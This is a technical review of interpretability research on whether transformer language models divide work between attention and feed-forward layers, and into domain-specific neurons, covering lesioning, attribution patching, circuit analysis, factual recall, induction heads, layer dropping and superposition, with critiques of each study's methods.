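If feed-forward and attention layers do different kinds of work, damaging them should produce different kinds of mistakes. To test this, researchers have borrowed methods from the study of aphasia, the loss of language after brain damage. In *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) looked for parts of two models linked to Broca's aphasia, which makes speech effortful and ungrammatical, and Wernicke's aphasia, which leaves it fluent but confused. They fine-tuned the models on patients' speech and ranked each part by how much it contributed to learning that speech. Disabling the top-ranked experts or feed-forward neurons impaired language more systematically than disabling the same number at random.

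In *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026) compared attention with feed-forward layers in five models of about 1 billion parameters. They set 25%, 50%, 75% or all of the weights in one matrix of one layer to zero. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash then checked the damaged models' 112,426 outputs for 21 symptoms, such as unclear meaning or endless repetition.

Damage to feed-forward layers produced at least one symptom in 59.4% of outputs, compared with 56.8% for attention. The mix of symptoms also differed. The Euclidean distance between the two sets of symptom rates was 3.73 percentage points, and it rose to 8.05 when the team set the whole matrix to zero. The distance remained when the team matched outputs by length, and the contrast between the two kinds of layer also appeared when a different model judged the outputs.

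The difference is therefore probably real, but it is small. Over half of the squared distance comes from one symptom, unclear meaning, which was 2.7 points more common after feed-forward damage. Of the eight symptoms with the largest excess after feed-forward damage, only unclear meaning and false starts showed a clearly reliable difference after correction for testing 21 symptoms. Roll and colleagues describe attention damage as especially harmful to fluency, yet false starts, a fluency symptom, were more common after feed-forward damage.

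They also question how closely the damaged models resemble patients. Unclear meaning occurred in 45.2% of the human samples but only 14.4% of the models' outputs, while repetition loops occurred in 10.9% of the human samples and 43.4% of the models' outputs. Some damaged models do resemble one type of aphasia more than another, as Wang and colleagues claim, but the overall patterns differ so much from those of patients that calling a group of neurons "Broca-like" could mislead.

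The design has a more basic limit as a test of modularity, because setting part of a whole matrix to zero can show that two kinds of layer contribute differently, but not that either contains separate parts for separate skills. When the team disabled one component in a single layer of a 7-billion-parameter model, the model showed no detectable symptoms, so other layers can apparently compensate.

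Pruning feed-forward neurons can also affect attention. *Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models* (2026) reports that deleting 30% or 70% of feed-forward neurons at random made attention concentrate on fewer tokens, although the attention layers' own parameters were unchanged. Deleting 50% did not fit the trend. Some of the harm from feed-forward pruning may therefore come from later layers attending to the wrong tokens.

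## Separate neurons for language and kinds of reasoning

Selective pruning ranks neurons by comparing their activity on two kinds of text, so a neuron can rank highly without affecting what the model writes. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) instead ranked feed-forward neurons by their estimated effect on the model's answer, for 46 tasks in six open models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. They concluded that language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning rely on largely distinct neurons.

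The four domains come from neuroscience, where imaging studies link each to a different brain network. Han and colleagues assigned tasks to domains on that basis, but they acknowledge that many of the tasks have not been tested directly against brain responses.

| Domain | Tasks | Example of a pair | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 8 | "The actresses" / "The actress" | stand / stands |
| Formal reasoning | 20 | 132 − 129 / 130 − 129 | 3 / 1 |
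| Physical reasoning | 9 | A rubber duck / an iron chain dropped in water | floats / sinks |
| Social reasoning | 9 | Ali won / lost the competition | joyful / sad |

Formal reasoning covers arithmetic, logic, short computer programs and simple puzzles with numbers.

### Estimating a neuron's effect on the answer

The examples are minimal pairs, two similar versions of a problem with different correct answers. In most tasks only a word or a number changes, but in seven of the physical tasks the whole scene changes.

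To see whether a neuron matters for the difference, one could run the model on the original version, give the neuron the activation it has on the alternative version, and measure how far the right answer's lead shrinks. Repeating this for more than a million neurons would take too long. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once, from two runs of the model and one calculation of gradients:

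attribution = (a − a′) × ∂L/∂a

Here a and a′ are the neuron's activations on the original and alternative versions, and L is the original answer's score minus the alternative answer's. The gradient ∂L/∂a is the rate at which L increases with the neuron's activation.

For example, "The keys on the table" calls for "are", and "The key on the table" calls for "is". Three neurons might score as follows:

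| Neuron | Activation on "keys" | Activation on "key" | Gradient | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| B | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 5 | 5 | 2 | 0 |

Neuron A responds more to the plural and makes "are" more likely. Neuron B responds to the plural in the same way but doesn't affect the verb. Neuron C affects the verb most, but it scores zero because its activation is the same in both sentences.

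The formula assumes that the lead changes linearly with the activation. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) write in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* that such estimates are often inaccurate, and they average the gradient over several points between the two inputs to improve them. Han and colleagues used the simpler formula, then checked the results by actually replacing activations.

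For each task, they added up each neuron's scores over all the pairs and kept the highest-scoring 0.1% of neurons. This gave between 1,311 and 2,523 neurons per task, depending on the model.

### How much the neurons overlap

To compare two tasks, Han and colleagues divided the number of neurons on both lists by the number on at least one. The overlap averaged 12.9% for tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for tasks in different domains. In each of the six models, it was 3.5 to 5.9 times as high within domains as between them.

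An overlap of 12.9% means that two lists have about 23% of their neurons in common, and an overlap of 3.0% means about 6%. Two random lists would share only 0.1%. The difference between domains is therefore real, but even two tasks from the same domain typically share less than a quarter of their listed neurons. Each domain looks more like a family of related circuits than a single module.

A clustering program then sorted the tasks into four groups using only the overlaps. The groups closely matched the four domains, with an adjusted Rand index of 0.78, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is a perfect match. The researchers set the number of groups in advance, so the result does not show that the tasks naturally fall into four groups.

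All four domains have most of their neurons in the middle and late layers, and only language also has many in the early ones. The separation between domains applies mainly to the most influential neurons. When the team kept the top 5% instead of the top 0.1%, the overlap was 14.1% within domains and 10.2% across them.

### Disabling one task's neurons during another

Han and colleagues next disabled the top neurons for one task while the model performed another, replacing each neuron's activation with its value on the alternative version of the second task. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points when the two tasks were in the same domain and by 2.5 points when they were not. The experiment on T5's functional experts did not include this check for selective harm.

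| Domain of disabled neurons | Overlap within domain | Overlap with other domains | Points lost within domain | Points lost in other domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 9.9% | 1.0% | 20.4 | 0.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 14.2% | 3.1% | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Physical reasoning | 12.7% | 4.7% | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 8.6% | 3.0% | 7.9 | 2.0 |

Formal reasoning dominates the average of 25.9 points because its 20 tasks account for 380 of the 580 same-domain combinations. If each domain counted equally, the average would be about 19 points.

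The evidence is strongest for language and weakest for social reasoning. Disabling neurons from the other domains lowered performance on the social tasks by 3.7 points, nearly half the drop caused by disabling social neurons. Neither this comparison nor the one in the table was statistically significant for social reasoning (p = 0.146 and 0.074).

The size of the losses also depends heavily on the kind of ablation. Replacing a neuron's activation with the one from the alternative version removes the neuron's contribution and also pushes the model towards the wrong answer. The next table shows the points lost within each domain in Qwen2.5-32B for three kinds of replacement.

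| Domain | Alternative version | Mean | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 19.6 | 6.2 | 8.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.9 | 8.0 | 6.2 |
| Physical reasoning | 14.9 | 1.8 | 3.7 |
| Social reasoning | 5.6 | 1.9 | 1.5 |

With mean or zero replacement, tasks in other domains lost only 0.6 or 0.7 points, so the harm was still selective. But the model kept most of its ability without the disabled neurons. These neurons can influence the answer within a domain, but they provide only a small part of what the model needs to find it.

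One example shows the contrast in ordinary writing. The team asked Qwen2.5-32B how a rubber band left in a hot car differs from one kept at room temperature. The model made grammatical mistakes but got the physics right when its language neurons were set to zero, and it wrote grammatical sentences with wrong conclusions when its physical-reasoning neurons were set to zero. This is only one question, and the effect was visible only when the team disabled the top 5% of neurons. Replacing that many activations with alternative values in the same model reduced accuracy by 43.0 points within domains and 16.6 points across them, which is much less selective than replacing the top 0.1%.

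### What minimal pairs cannot detect

Comparing two versions of a task cancels out whatever they have in common. In one physical task, a person is trying to stack a bottle and a brick. The original version asks which is easier to stack, and the alternative asks which is harder. A neuron that represents bricks as easy to stack could have the same activation in both versions and score zero, as neuron C did. Neurons that score highly may respond more to the words "easier" and "harder" than to physics. Three of the four logic tasks have a similar problem, because one version asks which statement is right and the other asks which is wrong. The duck and the chain make a better test because the physical property itself changes.

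The main ablation also misses units that are equally active on both members of a minimal pair, because replacing an activation with an equal one does nothing. The keystone units that Ji and colleagues found, which many kinds of task depend on, could therefore be essential to all four domains without appearing on any list. Minimal pairs are good for finding what distinguishes one answer from another, but they can't show how much the domains have in common.

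Han and colleagues also scored neurons only at the last token before the answer. If neurons at the token "won" compute that Ali is happy, and attention then carries the result to the last token, the study does not count those neurons. The researchers did not score attention either, so the study cannot show whether attention is more or less modular than feed-forward layers.

### Looking for a language network

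Earlier work supports the separation of language from other abilities, although the methods differ considerably. In *The LLM Language Network*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) borrowed a procedure that neuroscientists use to find the language areas of the brain. They gave models 240 sentences and 240 strings of invented words, then selected the units whose activations were most reliably higher on the sentences. These units are coordinates of the residual stream after each block, not feed-forward neurons.

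In ten models, disabling the top 1% of these units badly damaged performance on language tests, while disabling the same number of random units had little effect. Given the start of the sentence about the quick brown fox, Mistral-7B repeated "fool" when its language units were disabled, but completed the sentence correctly when random units were disabled instead. Disabling even 0.125% of the units clearly lowered language scores. The same approach found specialised units for reasoning in only three of the ten models and for social inference in only four.

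Hanna and colleagues doubt that these results reveal a language network. Some coordinates have values up to 20 times larger than others in the same layer, and a procedure that selects units by differences in activation is likely to pick them. Setting such coordinates to zero can ruin a model's performance on any task. Mistral's nonsensical output is compatible with this explanation, since repeating one word suggests a broader failure than a loss of grammar. The random units are a weak control because they would include few of the extreme coordinates.

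Hanna and colleagues compared whole circuits in five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. They treated each attention head and each feed-forward layer as one part, and looked for the smallest set of connections between parts that preserved at least 85% of a model's performance on a task. All the other connections carried activations from an alternative input. The measure of performance is

F = (m_C − m₀) / (m − m₀)

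where m is the full model's score on the task, m_C is the score with only the circuit intact, and m₀ is the score when everything runs on the alternative input. If the right answer leads by 4 points in the full model, trails by 4 on the alternative input, and leads by 2.8 with the circuit alone, F is 6.8/8, or 0.85.

One study used five tasks about the form of language, such as agreement between subject and verb, and five that use language for something else, such as recalling a capital city or tracking which box holds an apple. If the model had a single language network, the circuits for the first five tasks should overlap strongly. The median overlap between two of these circuits was 15%, compared with 11% between one of them and a circuit for a task in the second group.

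Running one task with another task's circuit separated the two groups more clearly than comparing the circuits' overlap did. The median F was 0.11 between language-form tasks and 0.14 between the other tasks, but only 0.01 or 0.05 across the two groups, depending on the direction. Circuits evidently did a little better on tasks of their own kind, but even there they preserved only a small part of the performance.

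Han and colleagues may have found a clearer language domain partly because their language tasks are more alike. Five of the eight depend on whether a word is singular or plural. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) reports that several kinds of grammatical agreement share units, and Niu and colleagues found a single neuron in BERT for plural nouns. Shared neurons for grammatical number could therefore account for much of what looks like a language network.

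In all five models, the circuits also shared every feed-forward layer, and most of the connections common to all circuits ran between feed-forward layers. This fits Han and colleagues' finding that the domains share layers. Different tasks could still use different neurons within a layer, but circuits in which each layer is a single unit cannot show this.

### Reasoning or vocabulary

Tasks in the same domain also tend to use similar words. Social problems mention people and feelings, while physical problems mention objects and materials. A model that recognised only the topic might therefore produce the same groups without using separate kinds of reasoning.

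Han and colleagues use GPT-2 Small as a check, because it has learned many of the words but cannot do the reasoning. It answered both versions of a pair correctly in 77% of the language pairs, but in only 3% of the formal, 5% of the physical and 9% of the social ones. These reasoning scores were below the 25% expected from independent guessing because GPT-2 usually gave the same answer to both versions. Its neurons overlapped 2.7 times as much within domains as across them, but only 1.6 times as much when the language tasks were excluded, so the finer division between kinds of reasoning was missing.

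This rules out that the method produces four clear domains in any model. It is weaker evidence that the domains reflect reasoning rather than vocabulary, because GPT-2 barely distinguished the two versions of most reasoning problems and its attribution scores may have been mostly noise. A better control would be to test a large model on a task with social or physical vocabulary but no reasoning.

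The team also measured the similarity of the prompts in four ways, from counts of shared words to sentence embeddings, which are vectors that represent the meaning of a whole sentence. They ran the same clustering program on each measure. The best match with the four domains was 0.39, for sentence embeddings, compared with 0.78 for the neurons.

A further analysis tested whether being in the same domain still predicted neuron overlap after controlling for the prompts' similarity. It did for all four measures, but the coefficient for domain was 0.42 after controlling for the model's own token vectors and only 0.14 after controlling for sentence embeddings. Much of the apparent effect of domain therefore can't be separated from the meaning of the prompts.

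None of these controls accounts for the type of answer. The answer to most of the formal tasks is a number, and the answer to many of the social tasks is a word for a feeling. A neuron that promotes a particular number could help with a sum, a loop in a program and a numerical sequence, even if other parts of the model did the calculations. Format could also be a confound, since seven of the nine physical tasks use the same template, with two worked examples before the question.

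Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026), in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, tested vocabulary against ability more directly. They compared circuits in five models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on tasks such as these:

| Task | Input | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Calculate in digits | 2 * 1 + 3 | 5 |
| Calculate in words | two times one plus three | five |
| Spell out | 2 * 1 + 3 | two times one plus three |

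The two calculation circuits resembled each other despite the different symbols. The calculating and spelling-out circuits were less alike, even though both started from the same expression. Arithmetic circuits also did poorly on grammar. This is good evidence that, at least for arithmetic, the circuit depends more on the required ability than on the words or digits.

The division was imperfect. In Llama-3.1-8B, the circuit for spelling out could also do the calculations reasonably well, which Kisako and colleagues attribute to surplus connections in circuits of a fixed size. They also warn that low overlap does not prove independence, because a few shared connections may account for much of the circuits' performance. Their circuits include attention and treat each feed-forward layer as one part, so the results support separate arithmetic circuits but do not show that the separation lies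 in feed-forward neurons. Physical and social reasoning still lack a comparable test.

### Interference between skills

Han and colleagues suggest that models develop separate neurons because this prevents different skills from interfering with each other. Predicting the end of a detective novel, for example, might require grammar, deduction, a sense of the characters' motives and an idea of how a bullet travels. If the same neurons handled all of these, their signals could interfere, and training on one skill could damage another. The proposal is plausible, but the team did not vary the amount of interference or track the separation during training.

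They also argue that the models cast doubt on a common explanation for specialisation in the brain, which is that sparse activity saves energy, because nothing in a language model's training objective penalises active neurons. However, Li, You and colleagues found that training can make activations sparse even when there is nothing to learn. Pressure towards sparse activity can therefore exist without a need to save energy, and it might contribute to specialisation in models too.

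Language models could have picked up their brain-like division from their training data. They learn from text that people wrote, and people may write about feelings, objects and equations in different words and in different places. This makes the resemblance to the brain harder to interpret than the example Han and colleagues compare it to, echolocation, which evolved independently in bats and whales. Han and colleagues also mention a model with experts trained to match brain networks, which reasoned as well as before, but this shows only that enforced separation need not do harm.

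An experiment could distinguish interference from vocabulary by keeping the words constant and changing the reasoning. For example, a model could read that Ali dropped a favourite vase, then answer one yes-or-no question about whether the vase broke and another about whether Ali is upset.

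## How attention and feed-forward layers divide the work

Han and colleagues scored only feed-forward neurons, so their study does not show what attention contributes. A common summary of the transformer is that attention moves information and feed-forward layers store it. Attention moves information by design, but where information is stored depends on training, and the evidence that feed-forward layers store it is mixed.

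### How a model recalls a fact

In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) followed facts through the 48 layers of GPT-2 XL and the 28 layers of GPT-J. They used about 1,200 prompts per model, such as "Beats Music is owned by", and kept only those the model completed correctly (here with "Apple").

The model produces its answer at the last token, "by", so information about Beats Music has to reach that position through attention. To find out in which layers this happens, the team blocked attention from the last position to certain earlier ones. They did this by setting the match scores for those connections to minus infinity, which softmax turns into weights of zero. They blocked the connections in nine neighbouring layers at a time in GPT-2 and five in GPT-J, to make it harder for the information to get through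 in an adjacent layer.

Blocking the last position's attention to the subject, "Beats Music", in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. Blocking its attention to the rest of the prompt lowered the probability by 35% to 45%, with the largest drop in earlier layers. The last position apparently receives information about the relation first and about the subject afterwards.

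By that point, the vector at the subject's last token contains a lot of information about the subject. The team used the final vocabulary matrix to find the 50 tokens that scored highest for this vector, then counted how many of them appear in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, leaving out common words. In the upper layers, close to half of the tokens appeared there. For "Iron Man", the tokens included "Marvel", "Stark" and "suit".

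Most of this information depends on feed-forward layers. When the team set the outputs of early feed-forward layers at the subject's last token to zero, ten layers at a time, the share of related tokens in layer 40 of GPT-2 fell by about 88%. Doing the same to attention layers lowered it by less than 30%. Some of the drop may occur because zeroing ten layers gives later layers an input unlike any they received in training. But this is also true of zeroing attention, which had a much smaller effect.

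Attention helps pick out the answer, rather than only carrying a finished one to the end of the prompt. In the subject's vector, the right answer ranked about 1,000th among all tokens on average. Yet for 68.2% of the prompts, at least one attention layer added to the last position a vector whose top token was the answer. Feed-forward layers did this for 31.3%. When attention from the last position to the subject was blocked, the rate for attention layers fell to 30.2%.

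Some of the facts also seem to be in the attention weights. For a head with value matrix W_V and output matrix W_O, one can score how strongly it links a subject token s to an answer token a:

score(s, a) = e_s W_V W_O e_aᵀ

Here e_s and e_a are the two tokens' vectors, written as rows. When attention extracted the answer, the answer was among some head's top ten tokens for part of the subject's name in 30.2% of cases in GPT-2 and 39.3% in GPT-J. A few heads held hundreds of such links. The formula is an approximation because a head in an upper layer reads the enriched vector, not the original token vector. Nichani and colleagues had proved that attention matrices can hold facts, and these links suggest that those in trained models do so to some extent.

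In these two models, early feed-forward layers supply a broad description of the subject, and attention selects from it and probably adds more knowledge. Earlier work using causal tracing had emphasised the middle feed-forward layers more. The pattern isn't universal, since *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* found that factual recall in Qwen models depends more on attention than on feed-forward layers.

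### Copying from the text

Sometimes the answer is in the text and not in the weights. If a story mentions "Marta Quillfeather" and later says "Marta", a model can predict "Quillfeather" even if it never met the name in training. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) examines the attention heads that do this. Treating each name as one token, the mechanism works as follows:

1. A head in an early layer writes into each position which token came before it. The position of "Quillfeather" now records that "Marta" preceded it.
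2. When "Marta" appears again, an induction head in a later layer looks for a position that records "Marta" as the previous token, and finds "Quillfeather".
3. The induction head copies "Quillfeather" to the current position and raises its score as the next token.

The weights hold only the procedure, so it works for any pair of tokens, including pairs very unlikely to appear in the training data.

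In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), researchers switched off the induction heads of three models while the models predicted artificial token sequences. The models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters then did no better than chance. The 3-billion-parameter model did much worse but stayed above chance. Switching off the same number of other heads had little or no effect. This is a clearer case of functional specialisation than most found among feed-forward neurons, although it doesn't show how much the same heads matter for other abilities.

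Induction heads specialise in an operation that is useful for both code and prose. This may be one reason pruning whole heads separated code from general text so poorly in Pochinkov and Schoots's experiments.

Models learn these heads during training. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, studied a minimal version of the copying task and found that the training time before an induction head appears grows with the square of the text's length, so doubling the length would make the training time about four times as long.

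### Common words in one place, context in another

After the words "John gave a book to", a model could predict "the", which often follows "to", or "Mary", if the text has mentioned her. In *Distributional Associations vs In-Context Reasoning*, Chen, Bruna and Bietti (2024) asked which layers learn each kind of prediction. They call the first kind a distributional association, because it depends only on the last token. The second kind, in-context reasoning, combines several tokens.

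In one experiment, a small transformer with two attention layers and two feed-forward layers was trained on sequences that require both recalling a fixed association and finding information in the text. For example, the letter "q" might be followed by "e" half of the time and by a generic symbol, "#", the other half. In another sequence, "m" might replace "e", but "#" stays the same. Each sequence ends with "q", and the model has to predict what follows. It can learn "#" during training because the symbol never changes, but it has to find the right letter in the sequence itself.

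The trained model correctly gave "#" a probability of about 50%. When the team removed the second feed-forward layer, the model gave the right letter a probability of about 98%. The second attention layer had learned to attend to the letters that followed earlier triggers and to ignore the "#" symbols. So in this model, the feed-forward layer stored the fixed association, and attention could copy the right letter without it.

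### Why training produces the split

Chen and colleagues explain the split by how clearly each kind of layer can detect the association at the start of training. They analysed a simpler model with one attention layer and one linear feed-forward layer, side by side, with all trainable weights starting at zero. After one step of gradient descent, the lead of "#" over the highest-scoring letter is roughly

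from the feed-forward layer: η_f α

from the attention layer: η_v α / N

Here α is how often "#" follows the trigger, N is the number of ordinary tokens, and η_f and η_v are the learning rates of the two layers.

The factor 1/N arises because an untrained attention layer gives every position the same weight. The feed-forward layer at the last position receives the vector for "q" in every training example, so each example strengthens the same association. The attention layer instead receives an average over the whole text. With 65 equally common letters, "q" makes up only 1/65 of that average, and the rest varies randomly between texts.

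A higher learning rate for attention could make up for the weaker signal, but it would also amplify the random variation. To learn the association reliably, attention needs a number of examples proportional to N, while the feed-forward layer needs a number that grows only with the logarithm of N, so the feed-forward layer learns it first.

Attention is left with the letter that changes from text to text. Chen and colleagues prove that, once the feed-forward layer has learned to predict "#", the next update makes attention favour positions just after a trigger and, among those, letters over "#". The proofs explain well why the work splits this way, but they cover only the first steps of training in a very simple model, so they can't show how far the split goes in a large one.

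The split also depends on having a feed-forward layer. When the team trained a model without one, the attention layer's value matrix also stored the "#" association, mostly in directions it amplifies weakly.

For trained language models, the team used a method that Sharma and colleagues introduced in 2023. It simplifies a feed-forward matrix by keeping only the directions that the matrix amplifies most. Given "Madrid is located in", Pythia-1B originally assigned a probability of 49.9% to "the" and 7.9% to "Spain". After the simplification, "the" fell to 2.7% and "Spain" rose to 30.0%. During training, Pythia had learned to predict "the" long before it could pick out the right name in sentences such as the one about Mary.

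These results fit the theory, with some caveats. "The" is a valid continuation, since the unmodified model goes on to write "the north of Spain". Chen and colleagues also count "Spain" as in-context reasoning because predicting it takes both "Madrid" and "located in", but most people would call it a stored fact. On Geva and colleagues' account, early feed-forward layers would help supply it. The simplification tends to help in fairly deep layers, so the two accounts are compatible if early feed-forward layers add information about Madrid and late ones promote common words.

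The benefit for reasoning is also limited. With one worked example in the prompt, Microsoft's Phi-3 improved from 56.0% to 66.1% on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics. With the usual eight, its score fell slightly, from 82.7% to 82.3%, and Llama-3.1-8B's score fell from 56.0% to 53.8%.

### Dropping and sharing whole layers

If one kind of layer stored all of a model's knowledge, removing those layers should make the model much worse. In *One Wide Feedforward is All You Need* (2023), researchers trained translation models from scratch with fewer feed-forward layers than the standard model. The standard model has six blocks that process the English source and six that generate the German translation, each with its own feed-forward layer. BLEU measures how closely a translation matches a human one, on a scale from 0 to 100.

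| Feed-forward layers | Parameters | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Separate layer in all 12 blocks | 228 million | 35.6 |
| One layer shared by the six reading blocks | 186 million | 35.4 |
| One layer shared by all 12 blocks | 136 million | 34.5 |
| None in the writing blocks | 178 million | 35.2 |
| None in the reading blocks | 178 million | 34.7 |
| None at all | 127 million | 33.5 |
| One very wide layer shared by the reading blocks, none in the writing blocks | 228 million | 36.5 |

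Removing all the feed-forward layers from a model lowered its score by only about two points, and one wide shared layer did better than 12 separate ones. Sharing attention weights between blocks, by contrast, clearly reduced accuracy. In a decoder-only model, the design used for language models, one wide shared layer again did better than separate layers, by 0.3 points.

Studies of trained language models seem to find the opposite. In *What Matters in Transformers?*, He, Sun and colleagues (2024) removed half of the attention layers from Llama-3-70B and reported comparable performance. A later version of the study, *Uncovering the Redundancy in Transformers via a Unified Study of Layer Dropping*, reports that the model ran 43.4% faster with a 1.8% drop in performance.

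In the translation study, the remaining layers could adapt throughout training, so it tests what a model can learn to do without. He et al. instead test what can be removed from a model after training. Translation may also need fewer stored facts than the general-knowledge questions in language-model benchmarks.

Dropping attention layers works best near the end of a model. *Efficient Large Language Model Inference with Neural Block Linearization* (2025) ranks layers 22 to 25 of Llama-3.1-8B's 32 layers first for removal and the three lowest layers last. *Attention Is All You Need But You Don't Need All Of It* (2024) offers a reason: in Llama 2, deeper layers change the residual stream less than earlier ones, except for the very last layer. These results are slightly at odds with Geva and colleagues' finding that upper attention layers extract facts. Perhaps the remaining attention layers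 can take over, or the benchmarks rarely depend on the dropped ones.

Such results show redundancy, which is easy to confuse with generality. A layer is redundant if the model performs about as well without it, and general if it serves many functions. Suppose two layers both help with grammar in every sentence, and either would be enough. Each is general and, as long as the other remains, redundant. A third layer might be useful only for Icelandic. On English benchmarks it would look just as redundant, although it is highly specialised and removing it would make the model worse at Icelandic. The keystone units of Ji and colleagues are general but not redundant, since many tasks depend on them and nothing replaces them.

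In *ElastiFormer* (2024), skipping randomly chosen parts of Gemma-2-2B reduced performance on mathematics and programming problems at different rates. Skipping feed-forward layers did more damage than skipping attention heads, but a feed-forward layer is a much larger part of the model than a single head.

### Recall and reasoning in Qwen

In *Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models*, Fartale, Kattamuri and colleagues (2025) tried to separate recall from reasoning. They compared activations on 30 recall questions, such as naming the capital of France, with those on 30 reasoning problems, including working out Chickasaw grammar from a few translated sentences. They then disabled the layers, heads and neurons that seemed to specialise in either ability.

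| Disabled parts | Change in recall | Change in reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | −15% | −2% |
| Reasoning | −3% | −14% |
| Random, same number | −2% | −2% |

The harm is selective in both directions, and the random control makes general damage an unlikely explanation. But with 30 questions per ability, a loss of 15 percentage points would be only four or five questions. The two sets of questions also differ in more than whether they require reasoning. A Chickasaw puzzle contains unfamiliar words and a list of examples, so a neuron that responds to unusual spelling could be mistaken for a reasoning neuron.

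The paper's broader claims are weaker still. Its abstract describes a consistent pattern across the Qwen, Llama 3 and Mistral families, in which early and middle layers handle recall and deeper layers handle reasoning. But the experiments used only Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and the conclusion lists Llama and Mistral as future work. The layers the paper lists as consistently specialised in reasoning are 1, 2 and 18, while the recall layers range from 3 to 25. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that deeper layers handle reasoning.

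The experiment also ablated attention heads and feed-forward neurons together, so even if recall and reasoning are partly separable in Qwen, it cannot show whether that separation is related to the difference between attention and feed-forward layers.

### Moving addition into attention

The division of labour can also change when designers alter only the feed-forward layer. Smithline and Mascioli trained one-layer transformers to add 7 to a three-digit number, writing the answer one digit at a time from the ones digit. For 593, the sum is 600, so the model has to write 0, 0, 6, 0. Most of the work on each digit is local, but a carry can pass through several digits.

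They compared a dense layer of 256 neurons with a mixture of four 64-neuron experts, only one of which is active for each token. All the models learned the task perfectly. They then set the feed-forward output to zero and counted how many digits were still correct. Guessing would get about 10% of the digits right.

| Feed-forward layer | Digits correct without it |
|---|---|
| Dense, 256 neurons | 11.9% |
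| Dense, 64 neurons | 23.7% |
| Four experts, trained router | 44.3% |
| Four experts, frozen random router | 49.1% |
| Four experts, two used per token | 18.7% |

In the model with experts, attention learned to do much more of the addition, partly because each token has fewer neurons available. A dense layer of only 64 neurons produced about 12 of the 32 points of difference, and dividing the tokens among experts accounts for the rest. Giving each token two experts removed most of the effect.

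The frozen router is the control most relevant to modularity. Its weights stayed at their random initial values, so it could not learn to send each kind of digit to a suitable expert, yet the shift towards attention was at least as large as with a trained router. The shift therefore does not require learned routing, although the experts could still adapt to the tokens they received. The experiment could have missed a modest contribution from learned routing, because each design had five training runs and results varied by about ten points between runs.

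The shift also appears in the intact models, where attention contributed about 60% of the correct answer's score with experts and about 40% with a dense layer. But the effect depends on whether attention is able to do the task. For addition modulo 113, the model with experts got only 7.5% right without its feed-forward layer, compared with 1.3% for the dense model. For counting how often each token occurs in a sequence, both models fell to about chance. Smithline and Mascioli don't claim that large models behave the same way.

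### A network without attention

Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, went further and removed attention. Their task is to complete a pattern of arbitrary tokens. Given "cup tree tree, lamp fish", the model should answer "fish", because the first three words have the form ABB. Given "cup tree cup, lamp fish", it should answer "lamp".

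One way to test whether a network represents the rule separately from the particular words is to take the average difference between its activations on ABB and ABA examples and add it to the activations on a new ABA prompt. If the network does represent the rule separately, its answer should switch to the one that ABB would give. In transformers, the answer never switched when training used a vocabulary of 50 tokens, and almost always did with 500 or more. A model trained on few tokens can apparently succeed for a while by learning statistics about individual tokens, while an abstract rule is easier to learn when there are many.

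A plain network of fully connected layers, trained on 10,000 different tokens, switched its answer in 100% of cases in all five runs. It took about 40,000 training steps to master the task, compared with 20,000 for the transformer, but it had less than a fifth of the parameters. Li and Webb conclude that diverse data, not the architecture, is the main reason such mechanisms develop.

That is good evidence that attention isn't necessary for learning an abstract rule, but it doesn't show that a transformer's feed-forward layers could learn one on their own. The plain network received the vectors of all the tokens joined into one long vector, so its first matrix could compare "tree" with "tree". Without attention, a feed-forward layer at the last position of a transformer would receive only the vector for "fish". Joining the vectors is another way of mixing positions, but it needs separate weights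 for every position and works only up to a fixed length, here 16 tokens. Li and Webb also don't establish how the network carries out the rule.

### What the architecture forces

In a standard transformer, only attention can combine information from different positions. Vaswani and colleagues note that a feed-forward layer is equivalent to convolutions with a window one token wide. Without attention, the prediction after "Marta" could depend only on that token and its place in the text, no matter how long the model trained. Copying from context therefore requires attention, although feed-forward layers can process the copied information afterwards.

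Attention is less strictly constrained. Once the attention weights are fixed for a given text, a head's output is a linear function of the vectors it reads, so a feed-forward neuron is better suited to a response that requires two features to be present in the same vector. But the attention weights depend nonlinearly on the text, which gives attention enough flexibility to do part of an addition.

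The architecture doesn't determine where a model stores facts, which layers predict common words, or how much of a calculation attention does. Both attention and feed-forward weights can store facts, and GPT and Qwen models seem to differ in how much they rely on each. The feed-forward layer learned the association with "#" because it learned faster than attention, but attention learned the association when the model had no feed-forward layer. An engineer who removes an ability from a model's feed-forward layers therefore still has to check whether attention can supply it.

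## Whether the neuron is the right unit

Most experiments on feed-forward layers select, group or delete neurons, so they can only find modules made of neurons. But a model could separate two functions that use the same neurons, just as an attention head can separate two functions that use the same coordinates.

### Three features in two neurons

A network can represent more properties of a text than it has neurons. Elhage, Hume and colleagues call this superposition in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). They assume that each property, or feature, has its own direction in the space of activations. Two dimensions have room for only two perpendicular directions, so three features have to overlap.

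Suppose two neurons of a gated layer, whose activations can be negative, represent three features with directions 120 degrees apart:

| Feature | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| French | 1 | 0 |
| Code | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Law | −0.5 | −0.87 |

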